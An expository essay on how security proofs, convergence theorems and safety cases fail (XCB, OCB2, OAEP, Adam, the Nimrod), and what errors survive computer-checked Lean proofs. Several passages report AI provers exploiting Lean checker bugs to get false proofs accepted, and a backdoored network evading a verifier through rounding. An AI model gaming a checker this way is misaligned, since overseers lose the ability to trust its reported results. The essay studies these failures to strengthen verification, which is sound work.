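A false step in pure mathematics mostly costs other mathematicians time. Engineers and officials also use proofs and safety cases to decide whether a system is fit for use, and there a false step can expose people's data or kill them. It doesn't always do so, because a system may work well even when the argument for it is wrong. The five cases here had very different outcomes:

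| System | Argument | What happened to the argument | What happened to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCB, a way to encrypt disks | Security proofs from 2007 and 2013 | Both failed; the claim was false | Broken in 2024 and removed from its standard |
| OCB2, encryption that also detects tampering | Security proof from 2004 | Failed; the claim was false | Broken in 2018, though a small change repairs it |
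| OAEP, padding for public-key encryption | Security proof from 1994 | Failed; a different proof covers its use with RSA | Remained sound with RSA |
| Adam, a method for training neural networks | Convergence theorem from 2014 | Refuted in 2018 | Still in wide use |
| Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft | Safety case from 2005 | Wrongly accepted a fire hazard as tolerable | One aircraft lost in 2006, with 14 deaths |

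### XCB disk encryption

A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a new system could also break an older one that experts have attacked for years without success. For XCB, the older system is AES, a standard cipher that uses a secret key to scramble 16 bytes at a time. Disks store data in larger units called sectors, often 4,096 bytes long, and XCB uses AES to scramble a whole sector without making it longer.

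David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed XCB in 2004 and published a revised version with a security proof in 2007. The engineering body IEEE made that version a standard in 2010. Chakraborty, Hernandez-Jimenez and Sarkar reported the first problems in 2013. Their paper, *Another look at XCB* (2015), gave an easy attack on data that does not fill a whole number of 16-byte blocks. XCB filled the last block with zeros, so part of the system could treat two different messages as identical. The paper also identified errors in the proof for whole blocks and gave a new proof with a weaker guarantee. IEEE restricted the standard to whole blocks in 2021.

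The new proof had a fatal gap in common with the old one. To see it, split a sector into its last block B and the rest, A. Leaving out some padding, XCB first computes

Z = e(B) ⊕ h(A)

Here e is AES encryption, and h is a keyed hash, which uses a secret key to reduce its input to 16 bytes. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so combining with the same string twice restores the original. XCB generates a long keystream from Z and combines it with A using ⊕ to produce the encrypted part A′. It then encrypts Z ⊕ h(A′) to produce the last encrypted block, B′. Whoever decrypts the sector can recover Z from A′ and B′.

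If two sectors share the same Z, they share a keystream, and someone who knows the contents of one can read most of the other. Both proofs therefore depended on Z being unpredictable. Each hash value is unpredictable without the key, and the proofs rested on the unproved assumption that two hash values combined are unpredictable too. But XCB computes both with the same key. A simple hash, h(x) = kx with k secret, shows the problem. Nobody without k can predict h(10) or h(4), but h(10) − h(4) = 6k, and h(13) − h(7) is also 6k. Adding 3 to both inputs leaves the difference unchanged. XCB's hash behaves the same way, with ⊕ in place of subtraction.

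Bhati, Verbauwhede and Andreeva, in *Breaking, Repairing and Enhancing XCBv2 into the Tweakable Enciphering Mode GEM*, turned this into an attack on a target ciphertext (A′, B′):

1. Pick any non-zero string S and ask for the decryption of (A′ ⊕ S, B′). This changes Z to Z ⊕ h(S). Call the result (P, Q).
2. Ask for the encryption of (P ⊕ S, Q). This adds h(S) again, which cancels the first change and restores the original Z.
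3. Combine P ⊕ S with its encrypted form to get the target's keystream, and use that to read A.

The attack always works, and it recovers all but the last 16 bytes of a sector. The attacker must be able to make the device decrypt and encrypt chosen data, so a thief with only a switched-off disk could not use it. Wang, Mao and colleagues noted in *How to Recover the Full Plaintext of XCB* that one more request recovers those 16 bytes. They also found a seven-request attack that recovers the full plaintext in every version of XCB.

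One of those versions was a repair by Bhati and colleagues, which gave the two hashes separate keys and came with its own security proof. After Wang and colleagues broke it, Bhati and colleagues found the error in their proof. It was closely related to the errors they had criticised in the two earlier proofs, and was in the same case. They had bounded an event as very unlikely, but an attacker could force it every time. Wang and colleagues have since proposed a different repair, with a proof, that adds two ⊕ operations.

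Bhati and Andreeva (2025) say in *Breaking the IEEE Encryption Standard XCB-AES in Two Queries* that the weakness went unnoticed for more than 20 years and that designers unknowingly copied it into other schemes. They also say that IEEE has removed XCB from the standard. The IEEE (2025) edition describes a different method, EME2-AES.

### OCB2 and the missing check

OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and ISO/IEC (2009) included it among the six methods in an international standard for this kind of encryption.

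OCB2 combines each block of a message with a mask, a secret value that depends on the block's position, and then passes the result through a cipher E, such as AES. For every block except the last, it applies the mask again after E. For the last block and the tag, it applies the mask only before E, which takes less computation but gives less protection.

Rogaway's proof had two halves. The first showed that double and single masking are safe together, provided that nobody uses the same mask in both ways. The second showed that OCB2 is secure if its masked blocks behave ideally. Combining the halves required OCB2 to meet the condition in the first, which it doesn't always do. The sender meets it, but an attacker can make the receiver break it by cutting a two-block message down to one block and sending that on. The receiver then treats the first block, which the sender double-masked, as the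 last block and single-masks it with the same mask.

Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, notes that the 2004 paper touched on the joining step only briefly. He also points to the paper's formal definition of forgery, which determined an attacker's success without running the receiver's decryption inside the formal model. This made the receiver's uses of the cipher easy to overlook.

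The simplest forgery takes only a few lines. Write L for a secret value that changes with each message. The masks are multiples of L in an arithmetic where addition is ⊕, so 2L ⊕ 6L = 4L. Let ℓ be the fixed block that OCB2 uses to record the length of a full final block. If the sender encrypts the two-block message (ℓ, M), the ciphertext blocks are

C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ 2L) ⊕ 2L

C₂ = M ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ 4L)

The attacker then sends the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with M ⊕ C₂ as its tag. The receiver decrypts the block by XORing it with E(ℓ ⊕ 2L), which gives ℓ ⊕ 2L. The correct tag for that message is E(ℓ ⊕ 2L ⊕ 6L), which equals E(ℓ ⊕ 4L). The attacker's tag has the same value, because M cancels out of M ⊕ C₂, so the receiver accepts a message that the legitimate sender never encrypted.

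Akiko Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw in 2018 while rereading the proof for educational purposes. It looked tiny, and they tried several times to fix it because they strongly believed that OCB2 was secure. Within two weeks of their announcement, Bertram Poettering had found an attack on message secrecy, and three days later Tetsu Iwata had found a way to recover whole messages. The four combined their work in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019).

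Applying the mask on both sides for the last block too fixes the proof, so a mathematician might call this a minor gap. But the gap was fatal to the claim about OCB2 as published, which was the version people were using. Bernstein cites both XCB and OCB2 as reasons to count even easily fixed errors.

In January 2019 the responsible standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced a "major weakness" in OCB2, and the 2009 edition of the standard lapsed in November 2020. The voice-chat program Mumble had already adopted OCB2. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU31795 Cryptographic issues in mumble* (2020) lists the program as vulnerable for that reason, but rates the risk as medium and reports no known public exploit.

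The attacks don't work on the next version, OCB3. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) reports a small flaw in that version's proof too, due to an unstated condition on nonces, the numbers a sender uses only once each. If the nonces are too short, users can lose both secrecy and protection from tampering until they change the key.

### OAEP, a sound system with a faulty proof

OAEP mixes a message with random data before a public-key function such as RSA encrypts it. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway introduced it in 1994, and readers took their paper as proof that OAEP was secure with any suitable one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Readers thought this held even if an attacker could have other ciphertexts decrypted.

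Victor Shoup showed in 2001 that the proof covers only attackers who make those requests before they see the ciphertext they want to read. It does not rule out attacks by someone who has already seen that ciphertext and can base each request on it.

OAEP takes a message m and a random string r and computes s = m ⊕ G(r) and t = r ⊕ H(s), where G and H are public scrambling functions. (The real scheme also adds some zeros to m as a check.) Shoup imagined a one-way function that leaves s visible and hides t, but lets anyone alter the hidden t by a chosen amount. An attacker could then change s to s ⊕ Δ and alter t by H(s) ⊕ H(s ⊕ Δ). Together these changes leave r as it was, so the new ciphertext would decrypt to m ⊕ Δ. The attacker would ask for that decryption, which the rules allow because the ciphertext is different, and remove Δ to read m.

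Recovering s from an RSA ciphertext is essentially as hard as undoing RSA completely, so RSA does not behave like Shoup's imagined function. Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern used this fact in 2001 to prove OAEP secure with RSA, though with a weaker numerical guarantee than the 1994 paper had claimed. The gap was fatal to the original proof, but the system in use survived. Nobody could have known this from the 1994 proof, which did not use the property of RSA that the 2001 proof relies on.

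### Adam and a theorem that users did not need

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's error. Adam, a training method that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, divides each step by a running average of the size of recent slopes of the error, so that a few steep slopes don't disrupt training. Their paper included a theorem that Adam's average error approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights on convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl or a straight slope.

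In their 2018 paper *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar refuted the theorem. One version of their counterexample has a single weight x between −1 and 1. The error is 3x on the first step and −x on each of the next two, and then the cycle repeats. The total over a cycle is x, so the best choice is x = −1.

Suppose that Adam's running average of squared slopes keeps 10% of its old value at each step, and ignore its other refinements. Once the average settles into a cycle, the three steps are as follows:

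| Slope | Adam divides it by | Movement of x, in units of the step size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The total movement is +0.68, so x drifts towards 1, the worst possible value. The steep slope inflates the average just when that slope should have the most influence, and its effect on the average has mostly faded by the third step. Kingma and Ba's proof cancels a long chain of terms against one another, which is valid only if the divisor, adjusted for the planned shrinking of the steps, never falls, and here it falls.

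In practice, people set the average to keep 99.9% of its old value. The divisor then stays almost constant, and x moves the right way in this example. Reddi and his colleagues found other counterexamples that cover the usual settings, so the gap was fatal to the claim. Most people who trained neural networks still went on using Adam or close variants of it.

People had good reason to keep using Adam. The theorem assumed that the error was convex, which is not true of neural networks, so it never covered Adam's main use. People had adopted Adam because they could watch the error fall during training, and the refutation did not change that. In 2022, Yushun Zhang and colleagues proved that unmodified Adam does converge, in a weaker sense, if the user chooses a suitable setting for the problem.

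Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed a replacement, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest average so far instead of the current one. Their paper's main purpose was to correct a faulty proof, but in 2019 Phuong Thi Tran and Le Trieu Phong found an error in its convergence proof for AMSGrad. The proof, like the original Adam proof, treated certain settings as equal although they can change from step to step. Tran and Phong gave a counterexample to the faulty step and repaired the gap with a new proof for AMSGrad. They also proposed a modified version of the method.

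### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct in a compartment beside the fuselage. The danger had built up through design changes over 20 years: the original duct in 1969, an extra cooling system in 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment by 1989.

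The aircraft had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", so nobody had yet decided how serious a risk many of them posed.

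The fire hazard in that compartment was number H73, and it passed through three sets of hands:

1. BAE Systems identified the hazard but left it both open and unclassified.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that its work was complete. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports.
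3. The project team then worked through the remaining hazards and graded H73 "Tolerable", on the basis that a fire would be catastrophic but was improbable.

In the last step, the team read the grade off a grid using a severity and a likelihood, but the likelihood was wrong. The safety case called fuel leaks "Improbable", which meant that they might happen to one or two aircraft in the lifetime of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year between 2000 and 2005. Most leaks don't start fires, but if the team had begun from the real figure, it would have had to explain why this one wouldn't.

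Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as a form to fill in. The danger came from a duct next to the fuel, not from the flawed argument, and the aircraft was as dangerous before 2005 as after. But Haddon-Cave judged that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The gap invalidated the claim that the aircraft was acceptably safe, and the maintenance records contained the evidence needed to find it.

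Users of Adam would soon have noticed if it had stopped working. But the Nimrod's operators could not tell from decades of flights without a catastrophic fire whether the hazard was remote or the crews had been lucky.

### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, used OAEP to question the practice of security proofs. In a paper posted in 2004 and published in 2007, they pointed out that the OAEP proof was short, well written and famous, and that MasterCard and Visa had adopted OAEP in a payment standard. Because the proof had still gone essentially unexamined for seven years, they doubted that anyone carefully reads the long, badly written proofs of less famous claims. Their 2019 survey collects many flawed security proofs. Bernstein says that the flaws are often outright errors, and that the survey also covers correct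 theorems that people treat as stronger than they are.

Designers can also remove a safeguard because they trust a flawed proof. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk presented a protocol for agreeing on secret keys. He left out a check on incoming public keys because his proof appeared to show that the check was unnecessary. Menezes found a flaw in the proof, as well as attacks that the check would have stopped.

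Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied to the first paper in 2007. He called such cases "unfortunate (and rare)" and said they show why people must verify proofs carefully, since proofs are the only way to tell facts from conjectures.

As Bernstein points out, Goldreich gave no figures for "rare", and people are more likely to hear about a security proof than about the discovery of an error in it. Koblitz and Menezes claimed that mathematicians, unlike cryptographers, almost always scrutinise their major results before publication, but supported this with only two examples. They did not mention, for instance, a theorem that Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann published in a leading mathematics journal in 1994 and withdrew in 2003.

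The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose cryptographers have published 5,000 security proofs and 2% have a serious flaw. Goldreich could reasonably call that rare, and Koblitz and Menezes would still have 100 cases to write about. Famous failures such as XCB and OCB2 can't establish the true rate of serious flaws, but they are evidence that publication and standardisation don't guarantee careful checking. XCB had two refereed proofs, and the second came from people who had just found errors in the first. Several groups had published analyses of OCB before anyone noticed the fault in OCB2.

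### When an adversary is looking for the gap

A rare exception in a proof does little harm if it arises only by chance, but an attacker may be able to trigger it deliberately. The OCB2 forgery above needs a message block equal to ℓ, one particular string of 128 bits. If senders chose their blocks at random, a network carrying a billion blocks a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of producing one, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem. An attacker who can influence what the sender encrypts can have that block included, and the forgery then succeeds every time.

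More generally, suppose a system fails on a fraction f of all possible inputs. Over n random uses, the chance of at least one failure is about nf when nf is small. With f = 10⁻¹² and a million uses, that chance is about one in a million. If an attacker can choose the input, the chance of failure is roughly the chance that someone finds a failing input. A smaller f makes such an input harder to find, but it doesn't reduce the damage once an attacker has found one.

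This helps to explain why Adam survived and OCB2 did not. The counterexamples to Adam's theorem are also specially constructed, but ordinary training data does not arrive in the order that would harm Adam most. The theorem would matter more if someone could choose the data to make training fail. The Nimrod had no adversary either. The gap in its safety case was dangerous because fuel leaks were common. Good records could have given a fair estimate of that risk.

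Attackers can also use a route that a proof doesn't cover. *Provably insecure group authentication* (Mitchell, 2021) examines a 2013 protocol for confirming that every member of a group is present. Each member broadcasts a number, and everyone accepts if the numbers add up to a secret total. The security argument was meant to show that nobody can forge another member's correct number, but the protocol never checks individual numbers. A dishonest member who controls the victim's communications can learn the total by running the protocol with other people. The attacker then waits for the victim's number and sends, in the other members' names, any numbers that bring the sum to that total.

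Mitchell found that a successor published in 2019 was vulnerable to a similar attack by an outsider, despite having a much more formal proof. The proof implicitly assumed that attackers would only listen to messages, not change or block them. Each step may be valid under that assumption, so a referee who checked only the steps might have found nothing wrong.

Once one person finds a gap, others can build on it quickly. OCB2 was considered provably secure for 14 years, but less than three weeks passed between the first public forgery and full recovery of messages. The researchers who broke XCB and OCB2 published their results and proposed repairs. A criminal or spy agency that found the same gap first would have had good reason to keep it secret, so public records probably understate how often attackers exploit flawed proofs.

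## What errors can remain after a proof has been checked by computer?

A computer-checked proof can still mislead people if its formal statement is wrong, the checker has a bug, an assumption is false, or the real system differs from the one in the proof. A proof assistant would probably have exposed the false steps in the security proofs of XCB and OCB2, but it would not have protected the 2019 group-authentication protocol, whose proof assumed that attackers only listen.

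### What Lean guarantees

People and AI systems can use any method to find a Lean proof. Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step, so the kernel normally rejects a faulty proof produced by a bug in the proof-finding software. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But that statement may not be the one somebody intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes.

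This guarantee now covers very long proofs. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles and Taylor's argument. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Humans sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

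To trust the result, a reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it uses, which here means whole numbers, addition and powers, rather than all 13 million lines. If Claude had defined a modular form wrongly partway through, the proof would either have failed or have reached the same true conclusion by an unusual route. Anthropic also used a program called comparator to confirm that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

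Lean's axioms could in principle contradict one another, and Lean could then prove anything. But *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that some theorems, once proved, are true as long as the axioms are consistent. Fermat's Last Theorem is one example. If it were false, some positive integers would satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ with n > 2, and Lean could confirm that by arithmetic. Lean would then have proved both the theorem and its negation, so the axioms would be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to a proof that a program never reaches a forbidden state, because anyone could confirm a violation by running the program step by step.

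### When the formal statement is wrong

*Formal Conjectures* is a collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, many of them unsolved problems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that it held 3,604 formalised statements on 2 October 2026. By then its contributors had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, which are formal statements that don't match the intended mathematics. One statement can need several fixes and some errors may remain, so the 14% ratio of fixes to statements is not an error rate. The collection's compilers instead count 291 fixed misformalisations. At least 83% of those were translation errors, where the original wording was accurate and explicit.

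*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, 14 of which did not match the original. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. People tend to notice an impossible statement because every attempt to prove it fails. A weak one is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof that establishes less than readers think.

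The original text of a problem can also be too weak. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove Problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with a set of whole-number bases d, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1 (here ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1). It asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

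If the powers may start at d⁰ = 1, this is easy to prove. We list the powers of all the bases in increasing order and call the next one on the list N. For each base d, the powers below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1), so all the earlier powers add up to at least N − 1. If the earlier powers can make every number up to their total, S, then including N extends that range to S + N without a gap, because N is at most S + 1.

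Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle's proof was correct, but it did not cover the harder version Erdős had meant to pose, which does not allow the power 1. The Lean statement also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it.

Some misformalisations come from Lean's own conventions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, note that Lean's arithmetic always returns a value. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 and 2/0 are both 0. Suppose an engineer formalises "the load never exceeds the capacity" as "capacity − load ≥ 0", using natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof of this for any load, including a load of 3 on a capacity of 2.

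The same team ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and proved 398 faults, though some of these are duplicates because the versions overlap. In one faulty problem, a pattern was supposed to repeat after N steps and after no smaller number. The Lean version also required it not to repeat after zero steps, which is impossible. The assumptions therefore contradicted one another, so any conclusion could be proved from them in Lean. Similarly, if the rules for operating a system conflicted, it would be just as easy to prove that the system is safe when its operators follow them.

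### When the checker is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of it that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

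The *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes a bug that could make Lean's kernel accept an invalid proof. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "proof that 2 + 2 = 4", and the kernel checks a proof by checking types. A type can have parameters, as "list of X" does, and a parameter is called phantom if the type's contents never mention it. When the definition of a new type used that new type inside another type, the kernel built an auxiliary type and dropped any phantom parameters, so it never checked what they contained. An invalid expression placed there could lead to a proof of False, from which any statement follows.

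Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. The old version of nanoda did check those parameters, but an unrelated bug made it accept the invalid expression. Its maintainers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the code.

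Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely both fail by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can construct a proof that passes both checkers. The Lean exploit bypassed the front end and sent a definition containing an invalid expression straight to the kernel. An ordinary user was unlikely to run into the problem, because the front end would have rejected the expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the exploit also worked against comparator.

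More bugs soon emerged. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, meaning bugs that could let Lean accept a false theorem. Two of them, including the Collatz bug, could get past comparator when it was used without an outside checker. One bug, fixed later in August, came from a shortcut. The kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal, and if A equalled B and B equalled C, it treated A and C as equal. That is sound in mathematics, but the kernel's equality test misses some true equalities, so its answer about A and C could depend on what it had checked earlier. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two proofs of False.

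The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the 21 August release that included that fix. The release also fixed another bug that had let a false proof pass both Lean and nanoda. Claude had finished the Fermat proof four days earlier, and Anthropic had used nanoda as an outside check. The exploits that Lean's developers describe needed unusual input, and the theorem also has a human proof, so the bug is a weak reason to doubt the theorem. Rerunning an old proof through a corrected kernel is also much easier than asking another referee to read it.

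The Lean Language Reference recommends stronger checks when someone might be trying to deceive the user:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement, given everything the file imports |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra assumptions, including those in imported files |
| lean4checker | Replays stored proofs through the kernel, to catch theorems that bypassed it |
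| comparator with several kernels | Compares the statement with a trusted copy and builds the proof in isolation |

The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. This is sensible even if the AI system has no intention to deceive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that made Lean report success when it had not properly checked the theorem. Training can reward the use of such bugs, just as it can reward mistakes that human referees miss.

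In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a bug that the second check in the table would reveal. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function that extracts part of a text string. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program returned the whole string. Trail of Bits combined the two results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem.

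The proof relied on Lean running compiled code and accepting its output, which adds an axiom, so the problem was not a flaw in the kernel. The proof's list of axioms had four entries instead of the usual three, and a reader who looked only for the ticks in the editor would have missed the extra one.

Lean now also comes with two kernels that have correctness proofs. Writing such proofs helps find bugs, as Carneiro learned when work on a partly verified checker exposed a soundness bug. Some trust is still necessary, because all the checkers could share a bug and a person has to read the theorem's statement.

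### When an assumption is false

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice can take 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the worst cases require exponential time (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Many theorems showing that other problems have no fast algorithm either depended on this hypothesis.

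In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that, for every fixed c > 0, takes fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps once n is large enough. The proof comes with a Lean formalisation.

The theorems that assumed the hypothesis are still valid, and Lean would still accept their proofs. But "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, even if B is also false, so the theorems no longer give any reason to believe B. A list of axioms would not show the problem, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement, so someone has to read the statement and know that the assumption is false.

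Whether B is false or merely unsupported depends on the problem. Colouring n points with three colours so that linked points differ can be translated into a 3-SAT problem with 3n true-or-false variables, one for each pair of point and colour. The new algorithm therefore solves the colouring problem faster than the hypothesis allowed, and the earlier claim that this was impossible is false. For other problems, the translation works only in the opposite direction. Computer scientists had used a stronger version of the hypothesis, which has also failed, to argue that comparing two texts of length n takes roughly n² steps. That claim has lost its support, but the refutation does not by itself provide a faster method.

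A false assumption can also make little practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms still tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm does not harm anyone who relied on 3-SAT being slow to solve in practice. Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound.

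### When the proof leaves out part of the system

A proof about a computer system covers only the parts that its developers chose to describe. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

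In one system, the proof assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but the real network could. The verified code and the network each worked as designed, but the system failed where they connected. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test such connections, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

AI has since made proofs easier to write, so developers can verify more of the surrounding code. But errors still turn up at the boundary of what they verify. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes two bugs, neither of them in the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker disable the program, because nobody had specified that this must not happen. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that compiled Lean programs run on. Lean's official kernel also depends on that runtime. One of the bugs fixed in August 2026 was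 in a memory counter that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, which could lead to a proof of False.

Rounding creates a similar mismatch for neural networks. A verifier may be used to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter a network's answer. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found small changes to images that altered a network's answer even though a verifier had ruled out such changes. The same year, Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden backdoor that a verifier missed because of rounding.

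Some newer verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity argued that this is not enough, because the hardware that runs the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order. They built networks whose behaviour changed with the computing environment. A developer could avoid the problem by fixing the order of every calculation, but this would usually slow the network down.

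### Formal guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed using proofs to make AI systems safe. Their plan needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that the chance of a violation stays below a stated limit.

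This plan is attractive because nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. An untrusted AI system could design a controller and prove it safe, and a small checker could test the proof. The amount of work needed to write proofs used to be a serious objection. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009, spent about 20 person-years designing and verifying some 8,700 lines of code. Claude's 11-day Fermat proof is a different kind of task, but it makes that objection much weaker.

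Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the main difficulty is getting the symbols in a proof to describe the world accurately. Without that, a proof about the symbols doesn't protect people. He doubted that anyone could model the most worrying threats well enough, or collect the data such models would need. He also doubted that AI would help much with this before it was too late.

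An AI system might control a machine for making DNA. "The machine never makes a sequence on this list" is a claim about strings of letters, and a developer could plausibly prove it for the control software. "The machine never makes anything that could start an epidemic" is closer to what people want, but proving it would require a model that nobody has of how every possible sequence affects human bodies.

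Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. The developer could allow only sequences that experts have already approved, so nobody would need to predict the effects of the rest. This makes the proof much easier, but it stops the machine from making anything new, including new medicines. The experts could also approve a sequence by mistake. Someone would still have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, since an owner could replace its software or parts.

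Dickson's objection is strongest against broad promises, such as a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone. The Fermat proof does little to rebut it, because mathematicians had agreed on the theorem's statement for centuries and Claude did not have to model anything physical. The objection has less force against narrow claims about software, such as the claim that a program confining an AI system cannot open a network connection except through one gateway. Developers can state that claim precisely and test the hardware and connecting code that the proof leaves out. In a safety case, that claim would support the sub-claim that the AI system cannot reach the internet unobserved. Whether this is enough to make the system safe depends on things the proof does not cover, namely what else the system can do, including what it can persuade its users to do.

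## How can the record be turned into a probability that an argument fails?

A reviewer can't check every step of a long argument, so it helps to know how likely an unchecked step is to be fatal. We can estimate this roughly from the record of mathematical errors. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are so uncertain that the estimate should usually be a wide range.

### What small samples can show

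Lamport counted 28 serious errors in Bergman's reviews, and in 11 of these cases (39%) the result itself was false. With so few cases, chance could have shifted that percentage a lot. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 58%, and the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

None of the seven faulty statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* was fatal to the intended claim, but the true rate of fatal faults may still be above zero. If 35% of such faults were fatal, the chance of seeing none in seven would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%, so 35% is roughly the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 12 harmless faults in the low individual-degree paper gives a limit of about 22%. For larger samples with no fatal faults, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults, so showing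 that fewer than 1% of gaps are fatal would require about 300 gaps, all of them harmless.

The two samples measure different things. Lamport left out mistakes that were easy to correct, while the *Annals* list consists almost entirely of such mistakes. Bergman also read proofs, while the *Annals* team checked only statements. Pooling the samples gives 11 fatal errors in 35, or 31%, but that rate mainly reflects how many faults of each kind somebody happened to collect. If Lamport had kept 100 easily corrected mistakes, none of them hiding a false result, his rate would have been 9% instead of 39%.

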